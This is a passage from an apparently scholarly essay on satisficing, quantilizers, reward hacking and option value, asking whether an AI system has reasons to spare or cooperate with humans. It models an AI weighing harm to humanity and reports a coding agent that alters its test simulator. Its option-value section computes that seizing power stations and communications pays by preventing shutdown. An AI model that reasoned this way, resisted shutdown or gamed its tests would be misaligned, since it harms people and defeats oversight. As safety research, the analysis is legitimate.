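Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that a problem can remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, as when a doctor wants to know which combination of 60 possible conditions is most likely given a patient's symptoms. There are about 10¹⁸ combinations. In a belief network, finding the most probable one is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find one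 whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1, however low.

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that a quick, usually correct heuristic doesn't explain how people solve an intractable problem. If the heuristic sometimes gives a different answer, people are solving a different problem, and the theory should describe that one. Others say that people only behave *as if* they did the full calculation. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine this defence in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. It fails if "as if" means always giving the same answers, because any quick process that did so would solve the intractable problem. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, considers three possible meanings of "approximating" one computation by carrying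 out another, and finds problems with each.

These arguments count against describing a heuristic as a version of the full calculation that takes less work, but they don't show that the heuristic leads to bad choices. A defender can say that people have good heuristics without claiming that these come close to an ideal.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, respond by asking where good heuristics come from. They define an adaptation problem whose input is a set of situations, a way of perceiving them, a set of possible actions, and a score from 0 to 1 for how well each action suits each situation. The task is to find a mind of a given type whose average score reaches some minimum and for which the resources needed to run it stay within a limit. The minimum can be well below the best possible score but must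 be above zero.

They prove that this problem is intractable for three types of mind:

- one with a toolbox of simple heuristics, each of which ignores most of the available information
- one made entirely of specialised modules, each with access to only a little information
- one that trades the quality of its decisions against their cost, as in resource-rational analysis

The proofs start from a problem already known to be NP-hard. A teacher has a class of children and a list of trios who work well together, and must determine whether the class can be divided so that every child is in exactly one trio from the list. Rich and colleagues show how to quickly turn any such class and list into an adaptation problem in which a suitable mind exists if and only if the class can be divided this way.

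A classically rational mind is easy to find. One short program that tries every action in every possible situation and picks the best works for all environments, but it would take far too long to run. The three quick types of mind are easy to run but hard to find.

This weakens bounded optimality's answer to premise 3. If the system's choice is justified because it runs a good program, something must have found that program, and the theorem implies that no efficient method can always find one unless P = NP.

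### Easy inputs and slow searches

Kwisthout and colleagues suggest restricting the inputs to make the problem tractable. Finding the most probable explanation is tractable if the network has bounded tree width, which roughly means that its shape is always close to a tree. With 100 true-or-false statements and a tree width of 3, about 100 tables of 16 entries each are enough, whereas checking every combination would mean going through about 10³⁰ of them. Kwisthout and colleagues think approximation methods often do well in practice because researchers test them on inputs for which the problem is easy.

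Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the real inputs are easy. People's success at vision and everyday conversation is some evidence that the inputs there are easy. We have no comparable record of success with the far future, so we can't infer that its problems are easy too.

In a different reply, Lieder and Griffiths propose that people almost never have to find the best heuristic themselves, because most of the search has already happened through evolution, learning and childhood development. Millions of years may be enough for a search that could not be finished in the minute before a decision. Rich and colleagues answer that evolution is a randomised search, subject to the same limits as other computation, so more time helps little when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

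But evolution only had to produce minds that worked on Earth, not solve every adaptation problem, and the theorem doesn't settle whether that was one of the hard cases. Rich and colleagues suspect that it wasn't, and that the world is "friendly" in tending to present tasks that minds can solve. They add that this isn't yet an explanation, since nobody has said exactly what makes the world friendly. So the theorem doesn't rule out good heuristics, but it shows that appealing to evolution isn't enough to prove we have them.

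Training can do for machines what evolution did for animals. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that runs a sequence of decision procedures. They show that if an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal procedure for each running time from examples, the machine can, with high probability, assemble a program whose value is within a small margin of the best. This requires many training cases drawn from the same source as the cases the machine will face later.

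If a program scores well on sampled situations, a designer can also trust it without knowing whether a better one exists. This is enough for a program that sorts letters or plays chess. To test a program that chooses between cooperating and harming in the same way, the designer would need cases whose long-run outcomes were already known.

### How long language models reason

Deciding when to stop is now a practical problem for language models. Many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each extra word takes time and costs money. Several studies from 2025 tested whether that year's models reasoned at a sensible length.

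In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 worked problems and then controlled how long it reasoned. They shortened the reasoning by cutting it off and making the model answer, and lengthened it by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Longer reasoning raised the model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of only two problems.

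More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models simple tasks with distracting details. One type of question asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but includes an irrelevant statement about probabilities. On some of these tasks, accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer. The extra reasoning then has negative value even if it takes no time or compute, because it is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

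In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty, such as moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but beyond a certain difficulty they wrote less, although they had room for more, and their accuracy fell to zero. Giving up early can be sensible when more reasoning wouldn't help. Critics pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the best response to those was to notice this and stop. But the disc puzzles always have a solution, so the unsolvable puzzles don't explain the whole pattern.

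All three studies used problems with known answers, so the researchers could measure whether extra reasoning helped. Developers can use such problems to train a model to stop reasoning at a good moment, but they don't know the long-run results of cooperating with humans or harming them.

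## Choosing an option that is good enough

To decide whether to keep calculating, a system has to estimate what further calculation would gain it. Satisficing, the method Simon proposed, replaces that estimate with a standard called an *aspiration level*. The agent examines its options one at a time and takes the first whose value reaches that level. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, gives the example of buying a car. You decide what you need, such as an automatic gearbox and a price under $10,000, then look at the cars on the lot one by one and buy the first that meets every requirement. If none does, you go back and take the best of them.

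### When to take the first good option

Suppose the values of the options fall evenly between 0 and 1, and each look costs 0.02. If the best option so far is worth t, the next one has a probability of 1 − t of being better, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − t)/2. The expected gain from another look is therefore

(1 − t)² / 2

When t is 0.8, this equals the 0.02 deducted for each look. Another look gains more than it deducts if t is lower and less if t is higher, so the best rule is to take the first option worth at least 0.8. One option in five is that good, so the search takes five looks on average. The chosen option is worth 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.1 for the five looks leaves 0.8.

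Other acceptance levels give a lower net payoff. An agent that accepts anything above 0.5 needs two looks on average and nets 0.71. One that insists on at least 0.9 needs ten looks and nets 0.75, and one that insists on at least 0.99 needs a hundred and nets about −1.

In this example, satisficing is the optimal policy, but the agent can work out the level of 0.8 only because it knows how the values are distributed. If no option were worth more than 0.7, an agent with a level of 0.8 would examine every option, and it would never stop if the supply were endless.

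### How people search

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested whether people choose this way. Students at New York University picked from 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions. In one experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the largest amount 38 per cent of the time, and the amount they chose was on average $3.12, or 17 per cent, below the largest. With 40 options and seven operations, they missed it 65 per cent of the time.

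A second experiment recorded how people searched, which their final choices don't show. In each round, 76 students had up to two minutes and could change their selection at any time. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, and they learned which moment only afterwards, so it made sense to always keep the best option they had found so far selected.

Most students moved from smaller amounts to larger ones, as people would if they worked out one option at a time. They also tended to continue until they held more than a certain amount, which Caplin and colleagues estimated at $6.36 for ten complicated calculations and $15.54 for forty simple ones. A fixed level for each kind of round matched about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue when the calculations were simple, and about 78 per cent when they were complicated. Stopping at random would have matched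 50 per cent.

Two other explanations fitted the results less well. Students who found a large amount early stopped early, which they would not have done if they had searched for a fixed time. In the hardest rounds of the second experiment, students missed the largest amount 81 per cent of the time, but they should have missed it only about 44 per cent of the time if they had examined every option and made arithmetical mistakes.

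The students satisficed, but not optimally. Caplin and colleagues prove that the best level depends on the effort of looking and the distribution of values, not on the number of options. Students set a lower level when the calculations were harder, which is consistent with the theorem, but they also set a higher one when there were more options. In the second experiment, the best level falls during the round because later selections are less likely to count, but the students showed no sign of lowering theirs. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may use satisficing as a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many settings. An eye-tracking study by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

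In these experiments, anyone who finished a calculation knew exactly what the option was worth, but a system that examines a plan for cooperating with humans may still not know whether the plan is good enough.

### Settling for less when something better is in view

Satisficing, as described so far, is a way to save effort. Once an agent knows which of two options is better, it saves no effort by taking the worse one. In 1984, the philosopher Michael Slote defended a more radical view, that it can be rational or morally right to choose a satisfactory option even when a better one is available for no extra effort or expense. For instance, you might sell your house for a large sum even though you know you could get more without any trouble and would prefer to.

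Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of this view permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose that saving eight lives is good enough, and a machine is about to rescue ten people. The view would permit someone to switch off the machine and rescue only eight by hand. Some defenders reply that an agent may do less than the best only to avoid a personal sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this restriction does not solve the problem.

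Richard Yetter Chappell has proposed a version that limits how much willpower morality can demand. Agents must do as much good as they can with the effort they put in, which rules out switching off the machine. Slater rejects this version too in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, partly because holding back from violence can take willpower. If sparing a hated enemy would take more willpower than the limit, the view seems to permit killing him.

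Slote's view would allow a system to harm humans even if it knew cooperating was better by its own standard, as long as harming them was good enough. Limited computation does not support that choice, because a system that knows which option is better has already done the calculation.

### Good enough in most futures

Satisficing as described so far assumes that the agent can tell what an option is worth. Planners often can't, because they can list plausible futures but have no good way to judge how likely each one is. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend *robust satisficing* for such cases. The planner decides what outcome would be good enough and then chooses the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

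*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this rule as a guide to long-term policy. It focuses on Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND in which a computer simulates many futures and records how each policy does in them. In a 2000 study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology offered increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by adopting it.

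A smaller example shows how the rule differs from its rivals. The numbers are the value of each policy in five possible futures:

| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 44 |
| Bold | 200 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 64 |
| Cautious | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If 50 is good enough, an agent using robust satisficing chooses the steady policy, which reaches 50 in four futures. An agent who gives each future equal probability and maximises expected value chooses the bold policy. An agent using *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, chooses the cautious policy.

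Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the rule relies on the probabilities it was meant to avoid. If we score a good enough result as 1 and any other result as 0, and treat all five futures as equally likely, the steady policy's success in four of them gives it an expected score of 0.8. Counting futures therefore amounts to maximising expected value with equal probabilities and only two levels of value. The count also depends on how we divide up the futures. If cooperating is good enough in three of them and harming is good enough in the other two, splitting one of those two into three more detailed versions puts harming ahead by four to three.

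Defenders could count probability distributions instead, and prefer the option whose expected value is good enough under the largest share of the distributions the evidence allows. But measuring that share may involve assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves. Suppose three distributions give humans a 20, 50 and 80 per cent chance of keeping a bargain. If the system considers each distribution equally likely to be right, its overall probability that humans will keep the bargain is 50 per cent, and it could have used that figure to maximise expected value from the start.

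One reply is that the evidence supports only the whole set of distributions, so none of them is "the right one" and their weights are not probabilities of being right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing people will find this. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making often call the probabilities *unknown*, which suggests that one distribution is right. Anyone who counts futures cannot give this reply, because exactly one future will happen.

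The choice of standard can decide which option the rule selects, and it can also turn the rule into maximin. If we lower the standard in the table to 40, the cautious policy succeeds in all five futures and wins. In general, the rule selects a maximin option whenever the standard equals the highest worst-case outcome among the options. If we instead raise the standard to 60, the bold policy wins despite failing in four of the five futures, because no other policy ever succeeds.

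Mogensen and Thorstad see an advantage in robust satisficing over maximin, under which only the most pessimistic possibilities count. If two tax policies do equally badly in the worst case but one does much better under moderate assumptions, robust satisficing can reflect that difference.

They also defend robust satisficing using voting theory, treating each probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 40 per cent of voters favour a carbon tax alone, and the rest favour combining it with a subsidy. If each voter names one favourite, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two combinations, one with a small subsidy and one with a large subsidy, each may get 30 per cent, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters support every option they find acceptable. Most voters who accept one combination would accept the other, so their votes would not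 be split.

This defence works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed level. Robust Decision Making usually measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy in the same future, so adding an option can change which of the others are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad reject that measure, partly because an outcome can be catastrophic even when nothing better was possible. They acknowledge that another voting method may be better than approval voting.

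A fixed level still has a serious weakness when harm is irreversible. Because the rule counts only successes, the zero in the steady policy's fifth future counts the same as a 49 would. A policy that killed everyone in one future out of five would rank above a policy that always fell just short of the level.

Perhaps robust satisficing is better understood as a practical shortcut. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, considers how institutions should understand such methods. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a shortcut needs evidence of past success, and nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way.

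### An AI that satisfices

Some people hope that an AI with modest goals would be safer than one that always seeks the best result. Whether it would be depends on which options meet its standard. Suppose our system examines these options in order:

| Option | Value to the system | Reaches 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | no |
| Harm humans | 85 | yes |
| Cooperate with humans | 95 | yes |

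With an aspiration level of 80, the system harms humans, although cooperating would be better by its own standard. A system that compared all three options would cooperate. The satisficer would also cooperate if it examined cooperation first or had an aspiration level of 90, so satisficing alone favours neither harm nor cooperation.

An agent with a modest goal can also end up maximising. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents an aspiration level as a function that is 1 above the level and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function maximises its chance of reaching the level. If its goal were to make a hundred paperclips, it would disable anyone who might interfere, even if that only raised its probability of success from 0.99 to 0.9999. A satisficer that accepted any probability above 0.95 would not need to disable anyone, but its rule would still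 allow it to.

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a target reward that it can achieve. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning rule that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by how far its average reward exceeds the target. Suppose the agent has chosen action A 80 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 0.7, and action B 20 per cent of the time, with an average of 0.9. With a target of 0.6, the scores are 0.08 for A and 0.06 for B, so the agent stays with A. With a target of 0.95, both actions fall short, and the scores are −0.20 for A and −0.01 for B. The agent switches to B, but repeating B makes B's score more negative, so the agent eventually goes back to A.

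The study confirms that exploration does not settle when the level is too high. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) extends the same approach to choices that depend on the situation, again with the aim of stopping exploration once some action exceeds the level. An unreachable level would be dangerous in a system that can harm humans irreversibly, because the system would keep trying other actions.

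### Sampling from what people would do

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limited agent, the *quantilizer*, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, presents it as a way of making satisficing precise. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the probability that a person in its position would take each one. To choose, it does the following:

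1. It ranks the actions by how much value it expects from each.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution. With q at 0.01, these are the top 1 per cent.
3. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/q. If people would cause a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴. This holds even if the system's estimates of value rank every catastrophic action at the top. Similarly, the expected harm from anything the designers left out of the system's goal is at most 1/q times what it would be if people acted, as long as that harm is never negative.

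MIRI notes that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that can be a very effective way to get good enough results. A quantilizer would rarely build one if doing so were very unlikely under the trusted distribution. But it would not be unlikely under a distribution based on what AI engineers do, because they routinely train systems to maximise rewards.

The best choice of q depends on how much harm the designers forgot to measure. Suppose people's actions have an average measured value of 10, the top tenth average 14, and the top hundredth average 16, while the unmeasured harm from people's actions averages at most 0.1. Copying people guarantees an average value of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 guarantees 14 − 1 = 13, but with q at 0.01 it guarantees only 16 − 10 = 6. *When to use quantilization* explains that, for any given limit on how much the probability of an action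 may rise, quantilizing achieves the highest measured value.

### Limits of the bound

A 10⁻⁴ risk of catastrophe per decision can add up to a large risk over many decisions. If each of 10,000 independent decisions carries that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. If the risk per decision were 10⁻⁶, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

Quantilizing can increase risk more when a plan has several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular actions in a row, and a person would take each with probability 0.001, so the probability of all three is 10⁻⁹. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can raise each probability to 0.1. It would then take all three actions with probability 0.001, which is a million times higher. Quantilizing whole plans instead raises the probability of catastrophe by a factor of at most 100. *Quantilal control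 for finite MDPs* describes an efficient algorithm for a related method in worlds where the agent can see the true state at every step.

The bound also limits good results, so the quantilizer can reliably do only what people would already do fairly often. If people would find a cure for a disease with probability 10⁻¹², the quantilizer finds it with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee assumes that any hidden effects are harmful. If ordinary actions also have large benefits that the measure of value leaves out, such as keeping alive a custom that prevents wars, selecting the top 1 per cent could lose those benefits. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

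Designers also need a distribution they can trust. They could train a model to imitate people, but this may fail in new situations, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If an imitator has no data on how people act in some situation, it has no basis for giving harmful actions there a probability of zero. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.001 to a harmful action that people would never take. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 may then take that action with probability 0.1. No human has ever had the power to harm all other humans irreversibly and at will, so an imitator would have no data on whether people would use that power, which is the choice that concerns us.

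Cohen and colleagues study a constraint used in training language models, which penalises a system for moving far from a base model that predicts what people would write. Their main theorem treats the base model as an ideal imitator that gives more weight to behaviour a short program can describe. It shows that once something unprecedented happens, some policy close to the imitator earns nearly the highest possible reward. The policy's distance from the imitator depends on the length of a program describing the event, the reward and another number. Very high reward may be a bad sign, because a system might get it by taking control of its own reward.

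Training the imitator on more data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The theorem is less of a concern for a cautious quantilizer than for a loosely constrained system. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 stays within log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of its base distribution, and a program that short could not describe both a reward and an event in the real world.

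### How hard to optimise

Developers often use a simpler method called best-of-n. A language model produces n answers, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one it scores highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n, so best-of-100 multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 100, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set improves quality at first, then reduces it, because the answers picked are increasingly ones that the reward model scores too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and gives a method for finding it. Locating that point requires some measure of true quality, which nobody has for effects centuries away.

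Two papers describe how errors grow with optimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the true reward falls further below the ideal when the reward model's errors are larger and the penalty for leaving the base model is weaker. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the error at a given distance from the base model has a known limit, keeping the system within that distance limits how far its score can exceed its true performance. This guarantee is useful only if the known limit is small.

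*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares best-of-n with a softened version that sometimes passes over the highest score. When the errors follow a bell curve, the average error in the chosen answer grows without limit under best-of-n as n increases, but levels off under the softened rule. With a standard deviation of 1 and a softening parameter of 2, it levels off at 0.5. However, the softened rule's choice outscores an ordinary answer only about 64 per cent of the time, while the figure for best-of-n approaches 100 per cent.

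In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for limits on a larger scale. They consider an agent that perfectly optimises an imperfect description of what people want. Their example is a coding agent that manages a power grid and gets rewards for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

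Designers can fix any one failure of this kind, but there may be far too many to list. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a safe description must contain a minimum amount of information about people's preferences. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes the agent needs in case the first is unattainable. They think the description for the coding agent could require millions or billions of terabytes.

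That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that we can't infer anything about the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, from the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular than this. If we object to a blackout in one city, we probably object to a blackout in another.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a description with very little information can produce better results than acting without any, provided the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. The proof shows that a suitable description and degree of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

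A different approach uses a threshold to decide when an agent should hand over control. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which believes that a very low reward of −L is also possible. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step by familiar methods, and believes a new scheme has a 99 per cent chance of earning 1 and a 1 per cent chance of earning −1,000. The scheme's expected value is about −9, so the agent avoids it. Whenever the value the agent predicts falls below a fixed level, it gives control to a trusted mentor.

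Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor. They also prove that when the agent is optimising for itself, it never triggers an event from a certain class of simple, checkable events unless a mentor has already triggered it. If harming humans falls in that class, the agent will not harm them unless a mentor has already done so. This protection depends on having safe mentors and does not cover harms that have no simple description.

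### Forecasts hidden in the standard

A satisficing system doesn't have to compare every option. In the earlier example with reliable and unreliable humans, a satisficer that accepts any plan worth at least 7 might evaluate cooperating first. It would find that plan worth 7.7 and choose it without calculating the value of harming. Like a system that stops calculating when continuing isn't worthwhile, it would have a reason for its choice, contrary to premise 3.

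But the system still has to know that the plan is worth at least 7. If its goals extend over an unlimited future, this requires a long-run forecast, and Madani and colleagues proved that whether any plan is worth more than a set amount is undecidable. A system that discounts the future can get round this by accepting plans that fall up to 0.01 short. That doesn't help a system that lacks evidence about the far future, because it may be unable to tell whether even one plan is good enough.

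Designers could instead set a standard for a nearer-term outcome, such as having enough energy for the coming year, which can be checked without a long forecast. Premise 1 does not apply to a system whose goal covers only that year. But if the system's goal covers the next ten thousand years, someone needs a reason to think that meeting the yearly standard will serve that goal, and finding one requires the same long forecast.

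A quantilizer requires less prediction, since its bound on expected harm holds even if nobody can predict which actions are harmful. But the bound is 100 times the harm people would cause, and we know how much harm people's ordinary actions cause only through effects that have already appeared. Other effects, like those of Lenman's bandit, may take two thousand years to appear.

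## Whether uncertainty gives a powerful system reason to cooperate

A system that cannot tell whether cooperating with humans or harming them is better in the long run might spare them until it knows more, even if it doesn't care about them. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out this reasoning in 1974 for decisions that people can postpone but cannot reverse.

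### What waiting is worth

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that could become farmland. The owner knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest contains. Clearing the forest now rules out keeping it later. If the owner expects to learn what the forest is worth, waiting has a value of its own because it leaves both choices open. This is called quasi-option value, or option value.

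Suppose harming humans is worth 10 to the system if it acts now and 9 if it acts later. There is a 30 per cent chance that humans will turn out to be worth 30 to the system, perhaps because they invent something it needs. Otherwise they are worth nothing to it. If the system waits, it will find out which of these is true.

| Plan | Humans prove valuable (30%) | They do not (70%) | Expected value |
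|---|---|---|---|
| Harm now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Spare them for good | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, then choose | 30 | 9 | 15.3 |

The system should wait, although harming humans now is better than sparing them for good. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures what the delay contributes by comparing a later choice made with the new information and one made without it:

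E[max(sparing, harming later)] − max(E[sparing], E[harming later]) = 15.3 − 9 = 6.3

Option value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, Fisher included, left option value out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages. A system that did the same would harm humans immediately.

But Fisher also stresses that postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If our system learned nothing, waiting would be worth 9 whichever option it took afterwards, so the system would choose to harm humans now, which is worth 10. Option value therefore doesn't protect humans if the system can never learn anything about which option is better.

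The undecidability theorems do not rule out learning something useful. In the bargain over program T, for instance, the system might see T stop. Inconclusive evidence can also be useful. Suppose waiting gives the system a sign of humans' worth that is right with probability *a*, and the system acts on it. Waiting is then worth 12.6*a* + 2.7, which is more than 10 when the sign is right more than about 58 per cent of the time. Even a coarse forecast might be that accurate.

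What the system learns can also end its restraint. In the table, the system that waits later harms humans 70 per cent of the time. Option value is a reason to postpone harm, but it is a reason to cooperate permanently only if the system always expects to learn more or if what it learns favours humans.

### When waiting is risky

Humans might use the delay to switch the system off. Let *s* be the chance that they do, leaving it with nothing. Waiting is then worth (1 − *s*) × 15.3, which is 12.2 when *s* is 20 per cent and 9.2 when *s* is 40 per cent. The system does better by harming humans at once if *s* is above about 35 per cent.

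The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids spending money that cannot be recovered, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. Delay is the cautious option only when the irreversible losses come mainly from acting. A system that waits avoids taking human lives, which could not be restored, but it may permanently lose its chance to act.

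Uncertainty about humans doesn't always favour sparing them, because a possible danger supports waiting only if the system can detect it in time to prevent it. Suppose that humans who do not prove valuable will eventually build a rival, causing the system a loss of 20. If the system always finds out in time to prevent this, waiting is still worth 15.3. If it finds out only after the loss, and then harms them for a gain of 9, waiting is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (9 − 20) = 1.3.

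Near-term gains can also outweigh the value of waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the 15.3 from waiting is worth less than 10 if the system has to wait 43 years or more. A more patient system would wait longer to learn more, but it would also lose more if humans stopped it. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that, under seemingly innocuous conditions, more patient agents will give up more to control whether anyone presses their shutdown button.

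The size of option value is an empirical question. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same could be true of a system's uncertainty about humans. If harming them now were worth 16 instead of 10, the system would do it despite everything it might learn.

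The system could also take control from humans without harming them. Suppose *s* is 40 per cent, but the system can cut it to 5 per cent by taking over power stations and communications, which reduces its payoff by 1. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 15.3 − 1, or about 13.5, which is more than the system would get by harming humans now or by leaving them in control. Option value therefore gives the system a reason to keep people alive, but not to let them keep any power over it.

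### Letters to a future AI

Some writers have addressed these arguments directly to future AI systems. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) argues that even a system whose only goal is to make paperclips should preserve humanity, because killing everyone is irreversible and the system can still do it later if a good reason appears. The system's understanding of the world will keep changing as it learns, so Turchin advises it to postpone every irreversible act at least until it has finished improving itself and fully explored the universe.

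Turchin also argues that, to find out whether humans might be useful or whether it is in a simulation that tests its behaviour, the system might have to model other civilisations and much of the universe. If it spares humans, it can postpone these questions until it is far larger. Turchin suggests that this could use fewer resources than doing the calculations now, even counting the atoms the system would give up by not killing us.

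Those atoms are worth very little to a system that can travel in space. Turchin allows ten tonnes of material to keep one person alive on a space station, or roughly 100 billion tonnes for everyone. That is less than a hundred-billionth of the easily reachable solid matter in the inner solar system. If only atoms were at stake, a calculation that used more than this share of the system's resources would use more than the system could gain from it.

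But the system could save the same computation by harming humans without calculating anything. The reason to spare them is that it could return to the question later with humans still available, which is option value again. The figure also leaves out the danger that humans pose. Turchin accepts that this danger is greatest while the system is young, and that preserving the whole Earth, unlike a space station, would hold back a system trying to expand quickly. The system therefore has the most to gain from harming humans at the stage when it is least able to work out whether it should.

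The open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity adds that other AIs might trust the system less if it killed its makers and took their property, and that aliens might retaliate. The letter also warns that apparent success could be a trap or a simulation. These specific reasons for restraint could matter even to a system with unlimited computation.

A published rebuttal, written as advice to the AI, argues that a system able to make everything for itself doesn't need trading partners. It compares the warnings about traps and simulations to religious threats that nobody can disprove, and points out that a system that always gave in to such threats would never be free. It also argues that humans would never accept being ruled by machines and would keep trying to build new AIs to regain control. In the example, *s* would therefore stay high as long as billions of people remained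 free.

The part about threats nobody can disprove is persuasive, since it is just as easy to imagine a simulation that rewards a system for harming humans. Turchin answers that the cases are not symmetrical, because future AIs would have particular reasons to test younger ones for kindness. That may be true, but the claim needs evidence about who would run simulations and why.

The rebuttal's most damaging point is that the system would not need many humans. People who want to conserve sloths do not keep a billion of them, and a few thousand humans in a space habitat might be enough for anything the system later wanted to learn. Suppose the system harms nearly everyone now but preserves a few. It gets 9.8 immediately, and could later get a value *x* from the survivors if humans prove valuable. This plan is worth 9.8 + 0.3*x*, so it beats waiting if *x* is more than about 18 of the possible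 30. The survivors would also be much less able to stop the system.

Turchin foresees something like this and asks a system determined to kill us to do it reversibly, by freezing our brains or storing scans of them. Turchin estimates that information about humans would fit in a few milligrams of computing material. If so, option value would justify keeping an archive, but it is hard to see how it would justify keeping eight billion people alive. Turchin puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 per cent.

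### A system that doubts its own goal

All of these arguments concern a system that knows what it wants but not how to get it. Uncertainty has a different effect when the system is trying to do what humans want and doesn't know what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action whose value to a human, U, is unknown to it. The robot can do one of three things:

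- act at once, bypassing the human's off switch, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that U is 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −10. Acting is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows U will allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 by leaving the switch alone.

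Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human who knows the value of the robot's proposed action, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. As with option value, the gain comes from learning something before taking an action it cannot undo.

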